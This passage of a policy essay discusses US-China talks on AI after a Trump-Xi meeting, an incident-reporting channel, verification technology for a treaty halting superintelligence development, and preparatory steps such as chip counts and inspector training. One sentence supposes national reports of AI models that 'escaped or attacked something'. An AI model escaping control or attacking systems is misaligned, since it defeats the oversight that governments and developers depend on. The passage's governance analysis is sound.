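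The two governments have talked more than their public statements suggest. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they agreed "that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions.

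These are American officials' spoken accounts of a private meeting. China published its own record, but jacquesthibs describes it as short and not much more detailed, so it is unclear what the guardrails would cover or whether both leaders understood the phrase in the same way. In these remarks, neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned a halt, inspections or a limit on compute. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would be worthwhile, but it would not slow the race to build superintelligence.

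The incident channel is closer to what a treaty needs. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as an early step, and would start with confidence-building measures before adding restrictions. If each country told the other when its models escaped or attacked something, both might come to agree on how dangerous AI is. But a country could also hide its progress by reporting only minor incidents.

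Even willing governments could not enforce a treaty immediately. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A needs one to two more years of work. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Plan A sets the deal in 2029 because its story needed a date. If the Plan A team's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, 2029 would be too late. A treaty signed in 2027 might have to start with on-site inspectors.

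Governments could do much of the preparation for a halt without agreeing on how close superintelligence is or who will build it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start counting chips, train inspectors, test monitoring equipment and avoid building secret data centres. These steps would shorten the time between a decision to stop and a halt that both sides could verify. A chip count would also help a government that never intended to pause, by giving it a better idea of how far ahead its rivals could get.
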